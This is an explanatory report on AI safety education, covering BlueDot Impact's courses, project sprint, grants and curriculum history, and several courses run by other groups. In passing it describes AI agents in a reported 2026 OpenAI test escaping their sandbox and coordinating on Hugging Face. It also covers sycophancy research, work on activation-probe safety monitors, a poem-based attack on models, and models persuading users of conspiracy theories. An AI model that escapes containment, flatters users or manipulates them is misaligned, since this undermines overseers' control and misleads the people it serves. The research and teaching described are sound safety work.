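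The sprint puts more weight on public evidence than the old project phase did. Participants publish a blog post and a thread on X, and BlueDot Impact promotes the best projects. Some participants also present their work at its *Technical AI Safety Demo Day*, an online event with two- or three-minute talks followed by small-group discussion.

When the project is a separate course, busy people can stop after the reading and still have finished a course. A completion rate for the sprint would not be comparable with the 50% from June 2024, because the sprint admits only people who have chosen to do a project.

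AI coding tools have made the time limit less severe. In a March 2026 post for BlueDot Impact, Sam Dower advised sprint participants to have AI write all their code. He argued that 30 hours is too little time to learn both engineering and research, and that people learn to choose good experiments only by running many of them.

This is sensible advice for someone with six hours a week, but it makes mistakes harder to notice. Dower suggests that participants ask the same model to summarise the code, then question it until they are confident. A model that has misunderstood an experiment may also describe it wrongly, so reproducing a published result first is a better check. Employers learn less about an applicant's programming from a project done this way, though they can still judge the choice of question and the explanation of the results.

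### Two projects from January 2026

The January 2026 sprint lasted five weeks. BlueDot published at least 13 projects from it. BlueDot had selected all of these as "top" or "outstanding", so they show what strong participants can do rather than what is typical.

One project examined *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test by Cheng and colleagues for sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. The test is built partly from posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues gave models each dispute twice, once from each side. Across 11 models, the model agreed with both sides in 48% of cases.

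The test depends on both versions containing the same facts. Suppose a woman writes that she left her sister's wedding early because her child was ill. If the sister's version leaves out the illness, a model could reasonably side with each of them in turn. Wang found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that 52% of the automatically rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, but the rate remained substantial.

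Wang also ran the test on DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Its sycophancy rate was 49%, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3. Wang suggests that reasoning may make a model more consistent, but comparing one pair of models isn't enough to establish this. The check on the rewritten posts is more useful, because anyone using the test can act on it.

The other project tested whether a safety monitor works in a language it was not trained on. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes small detectors trained to read a model's internal activity and flag conversations that might lead to serious harm. Wiryadi translated the test conversations into Indonesian and ran the detectors without retraining them.

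Wiryadi measured how often a detector scored a high-stakes conversation above an ordinary one, where guessing would give 50%. The average fell only from 90.5% to 89.6% with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and from 89.7% to 88.7% with Google's Gemma 3 12B. Performance fell far more, by 6% to 13%, when the detectors moved from the artificial conversations used in training to realistic ones. He concluded that the larger drop was the more pressing problem for anyone who wanted to use the detectors.

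Both participants made the work manageable by starting from a published study and changing or checking one part of it. This approach can still fail if the paper lacks detail, as happened when another January participant, Mutalib Begmuratov, planned to repeat a study that used poems to attack AI models. In an account published by BlueDot Impact, he says he switched to another study after talking to his mentor. He then found that four models tried to persuade users of conspiracy theories in 85% to 100% of cases. Without expert help, a newcomer could have spent much of the 30 hours on the first paper.

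### Project grants in 2026

Sprint participants can still apply for grants. In March 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* offered $50 to $100 for first experiments and up to $500 for projects with promising early results. BlueDot reimbursed the cost of computing, paywalled papers and hosting, but did not pay for participants' time, laptops or general subscriptions to AI tools.

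By mid-April, BlueDot Impact had made 77 rapid grants totaling more than $50,000, or about $650 each. Most paid for computing and the use of AI models. BlueDot then raised the maximum grant to $10,000 and opened the scheme to events and other work.

The scheme has since expanded beyond sprint projects. In late November, BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* put the total at $4.3 million across 1,362 grants, an average of about $3,200. The maximum was $20,000, and grants could cover living costs as well as project expenses. BlueDot does not give a separate total for sprint projects. It now pays each grant as a lump sum, but it cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China, so some participants still have to pay for their own experiments.

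## How the curriculum has changed

BlueDot has made many changes to what it teaches, including moving projects into their own course. The technical course once dealt mainly with arguments about what AGI might do, and now deals mainly with ways to train, test and contain the systems that companies are building. The governance course used to explain policy ideas and now makes participants choose between rival plans. BlueDot explained some of these changes when it made them, but the course outlines are the only evidence for the others.

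### Ngo's list for early 2022

Richard Ngo's reading list for the January to March 2022 round had an optional introduction to machine learning, seven weeks of reading and a project. In *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, he explained that the first half covered the reasons to worry about AGI and the second half proposed technical solutions.

The curriculum's solutions began with methods for training AI on data from people. A system can copy what a person does, learn from people's judgements of its behaviour, or work out what a person wants by watching them. Ngo thought that each method was safer in some ways than ordinary training by reward, but that none could solve the whole problem.

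These methods become less reliable when a task is too hard for people to judge, so the following week covered breaking hard tasks into easier ones. In one assigned study, a model summarised short passages of a book and then summarised the summaries, so a person could check any step without reading the whole book. Participants also read about debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a person decides who is right. The last technical week included both interpretability and MIRI's mathematical work on how an AI system relates to the world around it.

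One early participant objected that all the required readings on misaligned goals now started from the assumption that AGI would have large-scale goals. Before the course, this person had believed that any AI trained towards an objective must pursue it as a goal, and had learned otherwise only from a reading in the first round. Ngo agreed that the question was important and replaced one reading with an excerpt on it from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Much of the case for worrying about AGI, including Bostrom's argument about self-protection, depends on AGI having large-scale goals.

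### The redesigns of 2023 and 2024

BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* still followed Ngo's list closely. Outer and inner alignment now had a unit each, as reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. Interpretability and agent foundations, MIRI's kind of mathematical work, also became separate units. The governance unit dealt mostly with strategy and building the field. According to the course's *Unit 7* page, relatively little work had yet gone into implementing specific policies.

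BlueDot redesigned the course before the next round, in March 2024, and judged each session by whether participants met its learning objectives. This affected which readings Jones kept. He removed an article about the chip maker Nvidia that had an average rating of 3.7 out of 5, but kept some other low-rated readings because he could not find better ones that taught the same points.

The new course had seven sessions. It gave RLHF its own session and combined the two units on supervising AI on hard tasks into a single session on scalable oversight. It also replaced governance with technical governance, dropped agent foundations, and ended with a session on how to contribute.

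BlueDot has not explained why it dropped agent foundations or gave RLHF so much more coverage. The added RLHF coverage is easy to understand, because OpenAI had used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which many participants were using every day by 2024. BlueDot's staff also wrote some of the material themselves. They found no good introduction to scalable oversight, so they wrote their own summary, which participants particularly liked.

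In June 2024, BlueDot Impact dropped the introductory week on machine learning, known as week 0, because people confused it with the icebreaker in the same week. It moved the essential parts into the first session.

It also added a session on three subjects:

- Adversarial robustness means making a model behave well even when someone is trying to trick it.
- Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training.
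- AI control means limiting the harm a model could do even if it is working against its developers.

Control had been part of the technical governance session, but BlueDot thought that it didn't belong there and that it took time from a crowded subject. The other two were active areas of research that participants had asked about and the course had missed. BlueDot also had an administrative reason, since most of its courses had eight sessions and this one had seven.

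Every reading in the new session had an average rating above 4, although some participants found the introductory video too basic. Jones reports that control seemed the least relevant of the three subjects. BlueDot considered removing it because later sessions did not build on it, there were few good readings on it, and people could easily learn it afterwards. BlueDot evidently changed its mind, because control is among the main techniques it now advertises for the technical course.

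Interpretability had the highest-rated readings of any session in June, despite complaints about its difficulty. The current course still gives it one unit, although some participants wanted two.

### The current technical course

BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* page lists six units for the Technical AI Safety course. This table compares them with Ngo's list and with the March 2024 sessions, before BlueDot added the session on robustness.

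| Unit | Early 2022 | March 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | AI and the years ahead | The technical challenge with AI |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment | What is AI safety? | Training safer models |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | RLHF | Detecting danger |
| 4 | Learning from humans | Scalable oversight | Understanding AI |
| 5 | Decomposing tasks | Mechanistic interpretability | Minimising harm |
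| 6 | Interpretability and MIRI's research | Technical governance | Start contributing |
| 7 | AI governance | Contributing to AI alignment | – |

The largest addition is the third unit's material on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and whether it would do something harmful. Participants choose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and spend an hour on how that company tests its models. Ngo could hardly have assigned this in 2021, when there was much less company testing to study.

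The fifth unit assumes that training and testing may fail. Participants look for defences that would still limit the damage, and for points where someone could interrupt the steps leading to it.

Three of the seven weeks in Ngo's curriculum covered what AGI is and how it could go wrong. The current technical course has one unit on this, because BlueDot Impact expects most people to have covered it in AGI Strategy. Someone who goes straight to the technical course will learn many safety techniques but spend less time on why people think they are necessary. BlueDot directs people who need an introduction to machine learning to AI Foundations, a separate self-paced course that takes two hours.

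BlueDot Impact once offered a more advanced course, Alignment 201. The course's podcast still has recordings of some readings, including an essay on whether findings about today's models will hold for more capable ones. BlueDot no longer offers the course and does not appear to have announced when or why it ended. Graduates who want to go further can now take the project sprint or apply to fellowships run by other organisations. These offer more research practice, but neither directly replaces a second course of reading and discussion.

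### Governance from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, BlueDot designed a governance course that built up a single argument over eight weeks. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course [Self-Paced]* sets out the same syllabus for people studying alone, at about two hours a week.

The first three weeks covered machine learning, catastrophic risks, and the difficulty of making AI safe. The fourth covered standards and regulations, such as requiring companies to test their models and protect them from theft. The next two weeks dealt with the risks that a country that regulates AI still faces from countries that do not. Cautious countries could try to stay ahead, for example by restricting exports of computer chips, and use their lead to reduce the risks. Or they could use treaties to bring in more countries, with ways to check compliance without exposing everyone's secrets. The seventh week briefly covered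 other ideas, including slowing AI down and building an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. The eighth was about careers.

BlueDot wrote several of the readings itself. Reynolds's copy of the reading list, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, includes BlueDot's introduction to safety standards and its summary of arguments for why misaligned AI might cause a catastrophe. A course built this way is easy to follow, but participants learn much of the subject in the organiser's words.

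BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2024-2025)* has a more conventional outline. It starts with how AI works and its promise and dangers, then covers policy tools, how governments and companies already govern AI, and proposals for the future. BlueDot does not give a reason for the change, but one likely cause is that there was more to describe after the EU AI Act became law in 2024.

BlueDot also varied the format in this period. BlueDot says its five-day governance course had 20 places per round, so the six rounds of early 2025 could have taken about 120 people. BlueDot's *AI Alignment Fast-Track* describes a similar five-day course on alignment, open to machine learning specialists, students, and managers of safety researchers. People could still work through the governance readings alone, in a version that BlueDot last updated in April 2025.

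BlueDot Impact's rethink that year led to a new governance course. The organisation planned to hire a specialist to design and run each subject, starting with governance, and to launch the new courses from late 2025.

### Frontier AI Governance, unit by unit

| Unit | 2023 course | Frontier AI Governance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI and machine learning | State of play at the frontier |
| 2 | Catastrophic risks | Power, windows and dependencies |
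| 3 | Challenges in achieving AI safety | The proposal landscape |
| 4 | Standards and regulations | Race conditions and power concentration |
| 5 | Non-proliferation | Contested questions |
| 6 | International agreements | Finding your leverage point |
| 7 | Additional proposals | – |
| 8 | Career advice | – |

The 2023 course began by explaining how AI works, while the current one begins by teaching participants to judge what companies say about it. It uses an incident from June and July 2026, in which OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when they escaped their isolated test environment and began coordinating with one another on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. For BlueDot Impact's *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card*, participants read an investigation by METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, and then the system card, OpenAI's own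 safety report, for GPT-6 Astra, a model released about two months later. They look for vague wording, facts that OpenAI gives little prominence, and missing information that a careful reader would expect to find.

In the second unit, participants map who has power over AI. BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* has them distinguish the legal authority to act from the staff, access and technical skill needed to use it. The first reading applies this distinction to the same incident and concludes that it is unclear whether any existing law required OpenAI to report it.

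The third unit replaces the single argument of 2023 with a choice between strategies. The main report in BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory* compares nine strategies by how much control they give governments rather than companies and how widely they spread that control. It also rates each for feasibility and for the risk of war, an AI takeover, or too much power in a few hands. Another reading examines the unstated assumptions in five American proposals. Participants then compare a halt to frontier development with a plan to continue under safety conditions.

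In the fourth unit, participants test the strategy they prefer. In BlueDot Impact's *Exercise* for this unit, AI has begun to speed up AI research so much that institutions cannot keep up. Suppose a participant favours a government regulator that must approve each new model. She might decide that the first problem would be speed, because a review takes the staff three months and companies now produce a stronger model every month. She could let the regulator suspend development automatically when a model passes certain tests. But this would give a few officials a great deal of power, and she must also say who would supervise them. She finishes with a one-page brief on how the plan must change and what that would cost.

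Ngo appears again in this unit, with an essay about the trade-off between central control, which is efficient, and distributed control, which is harder to break. The course designer applies the essay to governance and tells participants that this interpretation is the designer's own, not Ngo's. BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* contains several such personal comments. They make the designer's opinions easier to distinguish from the readings than in 2023, when BlueDot wrote some of the readings itself.

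The fifth unit covers disputed questions. In BlueDot Impact's *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed*, participants read a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies who want the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. They also read Anthropic's conditional safety commitments, OpenAI's account of how it paces its own work, and MIRI's draft treaty. On the costs of delay, they read a 2023 argument that a pause would backfire and Bostrom's analysis of when superintelligence should arrive, judged by the interests of people alive today. Each participant writes about a page defending a specific policy, including what it would restrict, who would decide, and what evidence would allow work to resume.

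The final unit is the personal plan described earlier, so it takes over from the careers week.

The course probably took about 40 hours well before November. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* page from August lists 4 hours 40 minutes of preparation for the fourth unit. With a two-hour discussion each, six units of that length would take 40 hours. The 25 hours listed in July were therefore probably already out of date. The same page marked three of the five contested questions as work in progress.

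### Why most people now start with AGI Strategy

In its 2025 plan, BlueDot wanted its courses to cover several layers of protection against AI risks, from technical alignment to society's ability to withstand harm. This approach, called defence in depth, assumes that any one layer may fail. Newcomers would otherwise have to choose a layer to work on before they knew what the others were, so the AGI Strategy course gives them an overview first.

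BlueDot Impact's earlier introductory course, *Intro to Transformative AI*, began with how AI systems work, what people are building and why, and the benefits AI could bring. *AGI Strategy* moves more quickly to what participants should do about AI.

An outline from April 2026, in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* page for AGI Strategy, shows the course close to its original form. Participants began with the future they wanted and then studied what drives AI progress. In the third unit, they chose one route to disaster to examine closely:

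- a small group using AI to seize power
- people gradually losing influence as AI takes over more of the economy and government
- an engineered pandemic
- the collapse of critical infrastructure such as power grids

The fourth unit covered three layers of defence: preventing dangerous training, limiting dangerous abilities, and withstanding dangerous actions. The fifth covered participants' next steps.

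BlueDot Impact has since rewritten much of this. In the newer outline, the first unit includes the Hugging Face incident and the third covers loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. Loss of control, the risk that alignment research mainly tries to prevent, was not one of the four options in April. The fourth unit now covers the technical challenge, ways to manage the transition to AGI, and objections to the arguments, instead of the three layers of defence. Participants end that unit by writing their own assessment of the situation.

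The last unit has changed least. It has three compulsory parts: choosing a focus, studying one area in more depth and making a plan. In April these took 2 hours 45 minutes, about as long as the preparation for any other unit. BlueDot Impact assigns Dewi Erwan's template for the plan in *Unit 5*.

The emphasis on action reflects what BlueDot wants from its graduates. A graduate who works on science and innovation in Nigeria wrote in *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy course* that the course moves deliberately from understanding the field to what a person can do. The graduate also liked that the course treats AGI as a matter of incentives and weak institutions as well as technology.

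The drawback of asking for a plan so early is that someone new to the subject, after about 20 hours of reading and discussion, may simply pick the area with the best reading or the most persuasive facilitator. A first plan is a poor basis for leaving a job, but it can still be useful if it leads to an easy test, such as a conversation with someone in the field.

### Too much catastrophe or too little

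After BlueDot's June 2024 alignment course, some facilitators said that its focus on catastrophic and existential risks was not clear enough. Jones agreed and mainly blamed the second session, which had unclear learning objectives and was the only one whose readings had an average rating of 4 or below. Participants could finish the course without knowing which parts of AI safety BlueDot most wanted people to work on. BlueDot had tried to correct this by steering their projects, but Jones thought steering was not enough and planned larger changes to the session for October.

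One facilitator said that the techniques taught in the course did not help people understand how to solve the fundamental problems of alignment. Jones reports the comment without answering it. BlueDot had removed the unit closest to those problems, agent foundations. However, a newcomer can learn how RLHF works in a week, but is much less likely to make progress on MIRI's mathematics in that time.

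Jones lists no complaints that the course focused too much on catastrophe. This may only be because people who think the risk is exaggerated have little reason to apply. BlueDot Impact now openly aims AGI Strategy at people who already doubt that AI companies have a serious plan.

The current courses include some opposing views. AGI Strategy has a part on objections, and the governance course assigns arguments against slowing AI. But those arguments are mostly about what to do, and many of the people making them accept that AI could soon become extremely powerful. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, starts from a very different forecast, but BlueDot lists it only as optional reading in its governance unit on strategies. Few participants in 2024 did the optional reading. Making the paper compulsory would take little time and would test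 participants' existing views more strongly.

### Governance seen from the United States

Since the complaints of June 2024, BlueDot Impact has become more open about how much its governance teaching focuses on the United States. It tells applicants that the Frontier AI Governance course draws heavily on American examples but also covers Britain, the European Union, China and international cooperation.

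The second unit's readings are more varied than this warning suggests. The six main ones include one on how China governs AI through technical standards, one on what Britain can do without new laws, and an international scientific report. Only one is specifically about American legislation, and none about the European Union, even though it has one of the most extensive AI laws.

Poorer countries now get less attention. In the 2024–2025 course, the unit on proposals had optional readings on a more global approach to trustworthy AI and on responsible AI in the Global South, according to BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7* page. The current unit has neither.

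The emphasis on the United States is reasonable in a course about frontier AI, because most of the leading companies are American and American decisions affect what they can build. It is less useful to a civil servant in Nairobi who wants to know what her own government could do. Another team wanted a global scope for its more advanced policy course. *Introducing Deep Dive* explains that the team considered adopting a ready-made curriculum, but that curriculum best suited lawyers in the United States.

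### Careers and technical depth

One participant in the March 2024 course wrote that the last few lessons, especially the one on careers, felt "out of touch and out of character" after such an educational course. Only 1% of survey responses included this kind of complaint. Jones replied that learning about careers in AI safety is part of an education in the field, and that BlueDot had told applicants the course was for people interested in such work. He did not plan to remove the careers session but said BlueDot would consider making the transition to it smoother.

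BlueDot has gone much further in the direction this participant disliked. All three of its AI courses now end with a unit on what to do next, and the technical one includes pages on jobs and three kinds of fellowship. BlueDot does at least warn applicants more clearly. Someone who only wants to understand AI can still read the material on their own, but would miss the discussions.

A larger group, 6% of responses, wanted a more technical course. BlueDot added optional technical exercises to three sessions and began work on a fourth. In June it introduced comprehension questions that participants marked themselves. Jones decided against separate courses for people with different technical skills, because some people found the course too hard and others too easy. He also found that few optional readings had more than about 20 readers, although some people may not have recorded what they read.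 Optional material therefore satisfies the keenest participants without changing the course much for the rest.

### What the courses leave out

BlueDot Impact excludes AI ethics (problems such as biased hiring software and how to measure fairness) and corporate compliance, two large subjects that many people would expect in a course on AI governance. It tells people interested in either subject to look elsewhere, and suggests professional certificates for those who need compliance training.

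BlueDot presents this as a matter of scope. In a course of 25 to 40 hours, a week on hiring software would leave less time for the risks BlueDot aims to reduce, and good courses on compliance already exist. The term "AI governance" still causes confusion because it is also the usual name for a company's internal rules on AI. This may be why so many rejected applicants had misunderstood the subject.

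The boundary is also less clear in practice. Frontier AI Governance covers companies' safety policies and their duties to report incidents, which a compliance officer would recognise as part of the job. AGI Strategy covers authoritarianism and, in its spring version, the gradual loss of human influence, which both concern AI's effects on society as well as the safety of a system. BlueDot leaves out evidence from current harms that could help with these subjects. For instance, a regulator's attempt to prove that hiring software is biased can show how hard it is to inspect an AI system from outside.

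### How quickly readings go out of date

Parts of the governance course have changed little. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* and *Unit 3* pages from March 2026 list nine main readings between them, and seven were still main readings in December. BlueDot had moved the other two to the optional list, one of them an argument that the best chance for AI policy had passed in 2025.

The readings have changed much more over a longer period. The unit on proposals in the 2024–2025 course had eight main readings. At least three remain in the current course, now as optional readings. They cover controlling access to computing power, safety commitments that take effect when AI reaches a certain level of capability, and the need for a clear idea of what success would look like.

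Readings about how things could go wrong tend to stay on the curriculum longest. *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, was on Ngo's 2022 reading list and is still optional reading on the current governance course. Forecasts go out of date sooner. Ngo's participants read an estimate that the computing power needed for transformative AI would probably become affordable within four decades, while BlueDot's current course page quotes the head of Anthropic saying that AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027.

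Readings about specific models can become outdated within months. One main reading in BlueDot Impact's *How should we handle open weights as models get more capable?* says the best open models, which anyone can download, are consistently six to nine months behind the best closed ones. In December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* calculated a gap of about three months. Epoch AI's October estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is still within the older range, but it covers only hacking skills.

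The difference affects the next exercise, in which participants write a page on how to handle open models. Suppose a closed model can help someone make a biological weapon. A nine-month gap would give governments time to prepare before anyone could download an equally capable model, but a three-month gap would barely leave time for a consultation. A participant who relies on the older figure could therefore recommend a policy that is too slow.

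In a milder case from the technical course, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* page on evaluations still listed the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in August 2026, though Anthropic had released that model in September 2025. The reading was optional, and people can still learn how to read a new system card from an old one, but it would be a poor guide to what current models can do.

BlueDot revises its courses while they are running, which helps keep the readings current. In June 2024 it replaced some readings and exercises to reflect three months of progress. Groups that copy its material do not get these updates automatically. TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, based its autumn 2025 fellowship on an almost exact copy of BlueDot's eight-week alignment curriculum, including the session on robustness, unlearning and control that BlueDot had added more than a year before.

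## Courses run by other organisers

BlueDot Impact lets anyone teach its courses without asking first. Other groups can copy and adapt its reading lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents, as long as they credit BlueDot, do not hold it liable for errors, and make clear who is running the course. Many of the readings belong to other people, so a group that wants to translate an article may need the owner's permission.

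A group running its own course has to find participants, facilitators and a meeting place, and set its own timetable. BlueDot offers its session plans, facilitator training materials and almost all of its software online, but does not host the software for other groups or provide technical support. BlueDot likes to hear afterwards how many people finished and whether anyone stood out.

People who take a local course do not get BlueDot's certificate, Slack community or career support, which BlueDot reserves for official cohorts, whose members have all passed its usual admissions process. An experienced local organiser can propose an official cohort and earn BlueDot's normal facilitator rate, but the cohort cannot go ahead if too few local applicants are good enough. Groups may not use BlueDot's name in a way that could confuse people about who is offering the course, so a group that issues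 its own certificate should put its own name on it and describe the course as "based on" BlueDot's, the wording in BlueDot's sample advert.

Colleagues can form a study group on the same terms. A company that wants an internal course has to contact BlueDot first, and BlueDot makes exceptions only for opportunities it considers especially valuable.

### Local versions in government and in Hungary

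In *AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government*, Abdullahi adapted BlueDot's introductory course for state and city officials in the United States. The five weekly 90-minute sessions took place on Zoom at 9 am. Each began with a 20-minute briefing, moved on to a discussion of how the readings applied to the officials' current work, and ended in smaller groups. With two hours of preparation a week, the series took 17.5 hours, compared with 25 for BlueDot's version.

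The session titles closely follow BlueDot's spring 2026 outline, starting with the future participants want and ending with a plan of action, but much of the content is local. Officials discussed what would happen to city tax revenue if office workers lost their jobs, and how to make agencies and their suppliers follow the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. BlueDot sends people who want compliance training elsewhere, so the NIST discussion is a good example of what a local organiser can add. The series was private and off the record, and Abdullahi does not appear to have published how many officials attended or finished.

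AI Safety Hungary, a national group that built its introductory courses on BlueDot's material, has published much more. Its groups mostly did the reading during the meeting, to help people with little free time. EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary's *Growing together* gives these figures for its introductory rounds:

| Round | Applied | Started | Finished session 4 | Completed | Share of starters who completed |
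|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 38 | 26 | 18 | 16 | 62% |
| Spring 2024 | 72 | 32 | 30 | 17 | 53% |
| Summer 2024 | 132 | no data | 36 | 22 | – |
| Autumn 2024 | 136 | 30 | 29 | 14 | 47% |

Applications more than tripled after the group began advertising more on social media and shortened its application form, but the number of people who started the course hardly changed. By autumn 2024, only one in ten applicants was completing it.

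The group split its course into two parts, the first ending at session 4. In spring and autumn 2024, almost everyone who started reached that session, and then about half left. Reading during the meeting may help people keep up in the first part, but it was evidently not enough to make them all stay for the second. Some may have felt that four sessions were enough.

From spring 2024 the group held its courses only online, to save money on rooms and reach people outside Budapest. Its sister organisation for effective altruism did the same and reported that completion rates were about the same online and in person, though it thought online participants probably felt less part of the community.

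AI Safety Hungary also taught BlueDot's advanced course, Alignment 201, in 2024, and 10 of the 14 people who started it finished. They found it valuable but somewhat outdated and too theoretical, which may help explain why BlueDot no longer offers it.

### AI Safety Collab

AI Safety Collab, a project of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), lets local groups share the work of running a course. Its technical course uses the AI Safety Atlas, a free textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA).

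In spring 2025, AI Safety Collab offered eight weeks of discussion and an optional four-week project. Participants chose a technical track based on the Atlas or a policy track based on BlueDot's materials. Local organisers advertised the course with templates, answered messages on Slack, and spoke individually to keen participants afterwards. AI Safety Collab also asked local organisers to provide facilitators, ideally enough for everyone they recruited, though it tried to help groups that had too few. ENAIS kept the same structure for the August to October 2025 round.

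The next round was much shorter. *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025) announced an orientation week and four weeks of discussion, from 26 January to 1 March, in groups of five to ten. All groups used the Atlas. The central team now handled applications, scheduling and software, and trained the facilitators. It expected local organisers to spend two to ten hours a week on recruitment, and at most three hours a week once the course began. Facilitators were unpaid because ENAIS lacked the money.

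Local groups can still adapt the course. AI Safety Collab advertised its first Spanish-language cohort of 2026 for February and March, with one facilitator in Mexico and another in Spain.

### What 63% and 54% measure

AI Safety Collab advertised a completion rate of 63% throughout its 2025 recruitment and 54% for the winter 2026 round. The first figure appears in a January 2025 call for feedback by Evander H., gergo and ENAIS (2025), in *AI Safety Collab 2025*, so it cannot include any 2025 course. It almost certainly comes from the summer 2024 round, one of two that AIS Collab Germany describes in its own review:

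| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 118 | 83 |
| Attended at least once | 63 | 60 |
| Completed | 30 | 38 |
| Completed, as a share of those who attended | 48% | 63% |
| Attendance in the final week | about 40% | about 48% |
| Projects submitted | fewer than 5 | 2 |

The January call attributed the 63% to "recent cohorts", but the figure matches only the better of these two cohorts. Across both, 68 of the 123 people who attended (55%) completed the course.

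The German review does not define completion. Completion cannot have required a project, since 38 people completed the summer course and only two submitted one. It probably did not require attending the last session either, because final attendance was only about 48%. The 48% is a better figure than the 63% to compare with BlueDot's June 2024 alignment course, where Jones reports 67% attendance at the last learning session. However, the German review does not specify whether the 48% is a share of everyone who ever attended.

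ENAIS published the 54% completion rate in December 2025 without naming the cohorts or defining completion. The four-week round had not yet begun, so the figure cannot show whether the shorter course retains more people.

The fall from 63% to 54% could reflect a change in who counts as a participant. In its 2024 figures, AIS Collab Germany counted people as active if they had attended at least one session. For spring 2025, it counted the 236 people it had assigned to groups, some of whom may never have attended. The completion rate depends heavily on this choice. In summer 2024, 38 people completed the course, which was 63% of the 60 who attended but only 46% of the 82 accepted. The later courses may also have kept a smaller share of their participants, since AI Safety Collab was growing quickly.

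According to CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses*, groups that teach from the Atlas commonly require people to attend at least 80% of sessions, read the textbook, join discussions and submit a project or equivalent to earn a certificate, though each organiser sets its own requirements. CeSIA lets groups use its name more freely than BlueDot does, and offers them certificates with its branding.

There is little evidence on what participants did afterwards. AIS Collab Germany surveyed participants in its winter and summer rounds, but only about 18 people answered the winter survey and eight the summer one. About a quarter of respondents in each round planned to pursue or explore a career in AI safety. About half of the winter respondents and a quarter of the summer respondents (two people) said they would not otherwise have become involved with the subject. The organisers called the results indicative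 and recommended a follow-up after three months, compulsory exercises and stricter rules for certificates.

### Saturdays with TARA

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches people to do technical work on AI safety, mainly by writing code. It uses parts of the curriculum of ARENA, a full-time course that lasts about five weeks, and spreads them over 14 Saturdays so that people can keep their jobs.

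The first round of TARA's course ran in Sydney and Melbourne from 1 March to 31 May 2025. According to TARA's paper *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, a typical Saturday lasted from 9:30 am to 5 pm. After an hour's lecture, participants worked through exercises with a different partner each week, taking turns to write and check code, with help from an online teaching assistant. They spent the last three weeks on a project. Outside the Saturday sessions, they studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes in each ordinary week, so the course took roughly 140 hours in total, compared with 80 for BlueDot's three technical courses.

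Fourteen Saturdays were too few to cover the full ARENA curriculum, which the organisers calculated would take 25 weeks at the same pace. They left out reinforcement learning (training systems by reward), which several participants had wanted to study, and listed it among the subjects for 2026.

TARA chose 21 people from 46 applicants using only their written applications, and 19 of the 21 (90%) completed the course. Completing it meant finishing a project and attending at least 10 of the 14 Saturdays, so someone with a family or occasional weekend work could miss up to four.

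Each participant also paid a deposit of A$150 and got A$165 back for finishing. *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program* describes a 2022 programme that offered $1,000 to anyone who was eligible to work in the United States and completed an eight-week introduction to machine learning safety, at five or more hours a week.

TARA's completion rate is close to that of ARENA, the full-time course, even though TARA was far less selective. In its eighth round, ARENA made 30 offers from 571 applications, and 26 of the 27 people who started finished. TARA's cohort had only 21 people, so two more dropouts would have lowered its rate to 81%. The deposit, the weekly partner and meeting in person may all have helped TARA keep people, but one cohort of that size is not enough to tell which mattered.

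According to TARA, 45% of the first cohort had full-time professional jobs, so the 90% completion rate is not specific to working professionals. The length was about right for 37% of participants, a little too long for 37% and a little too short for 26%. Some felt held back by working with a partner at a very different level. On average, participants put their chance of finishing the ARENA material alone at 42%.

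By the end of the course, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme and three had part-time AI safety roles. Six months later, TARA reported that 29% had won further competitive fellowships and 29% had moved into AI safety roles. According to the latest figures, in *Zac Broeren's Quick Takes*, 9 of the 15 graduates TARA had tracked (60%) had secured a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. The share of all 19 graduates could be between 47% and 68%, depending on the outcomes of the four who were not tracked. Many of these fellowships are further training, so the 60% is not an employment rate.

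One of TARA's other figures has changed without explanation. Its 2025 report says 15 of the 19 graduates (79%) were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety than before. When recruiting for 2026, TARA gave the figure as 89%, which would be 17 graduates.

TARA's first round cost A$18,880, or A$899 per participant. The cost was low because the organisers were volunteers or paid from other grants, and both venues were free. For later rounds, TARA advertised for teachers at A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week. Over 14 weeks, that comes to A$14,560 per teacher, or A$560 per participant if each teacher has 26 people across two cities, as TARA planned for early 2026.

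The course has grown quickly. *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick Takes* reported that the round that began in March 2026 had about 75 accepted participants in six cities, with nine places still open weeks after the application deadline. For the second round of 2026, TARA considered 12 cities, including Auckland and Delhi. The course is free, but attendance in person is compulsory, so people who live outside the host cities cannot take part.

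### Other part-time programmes

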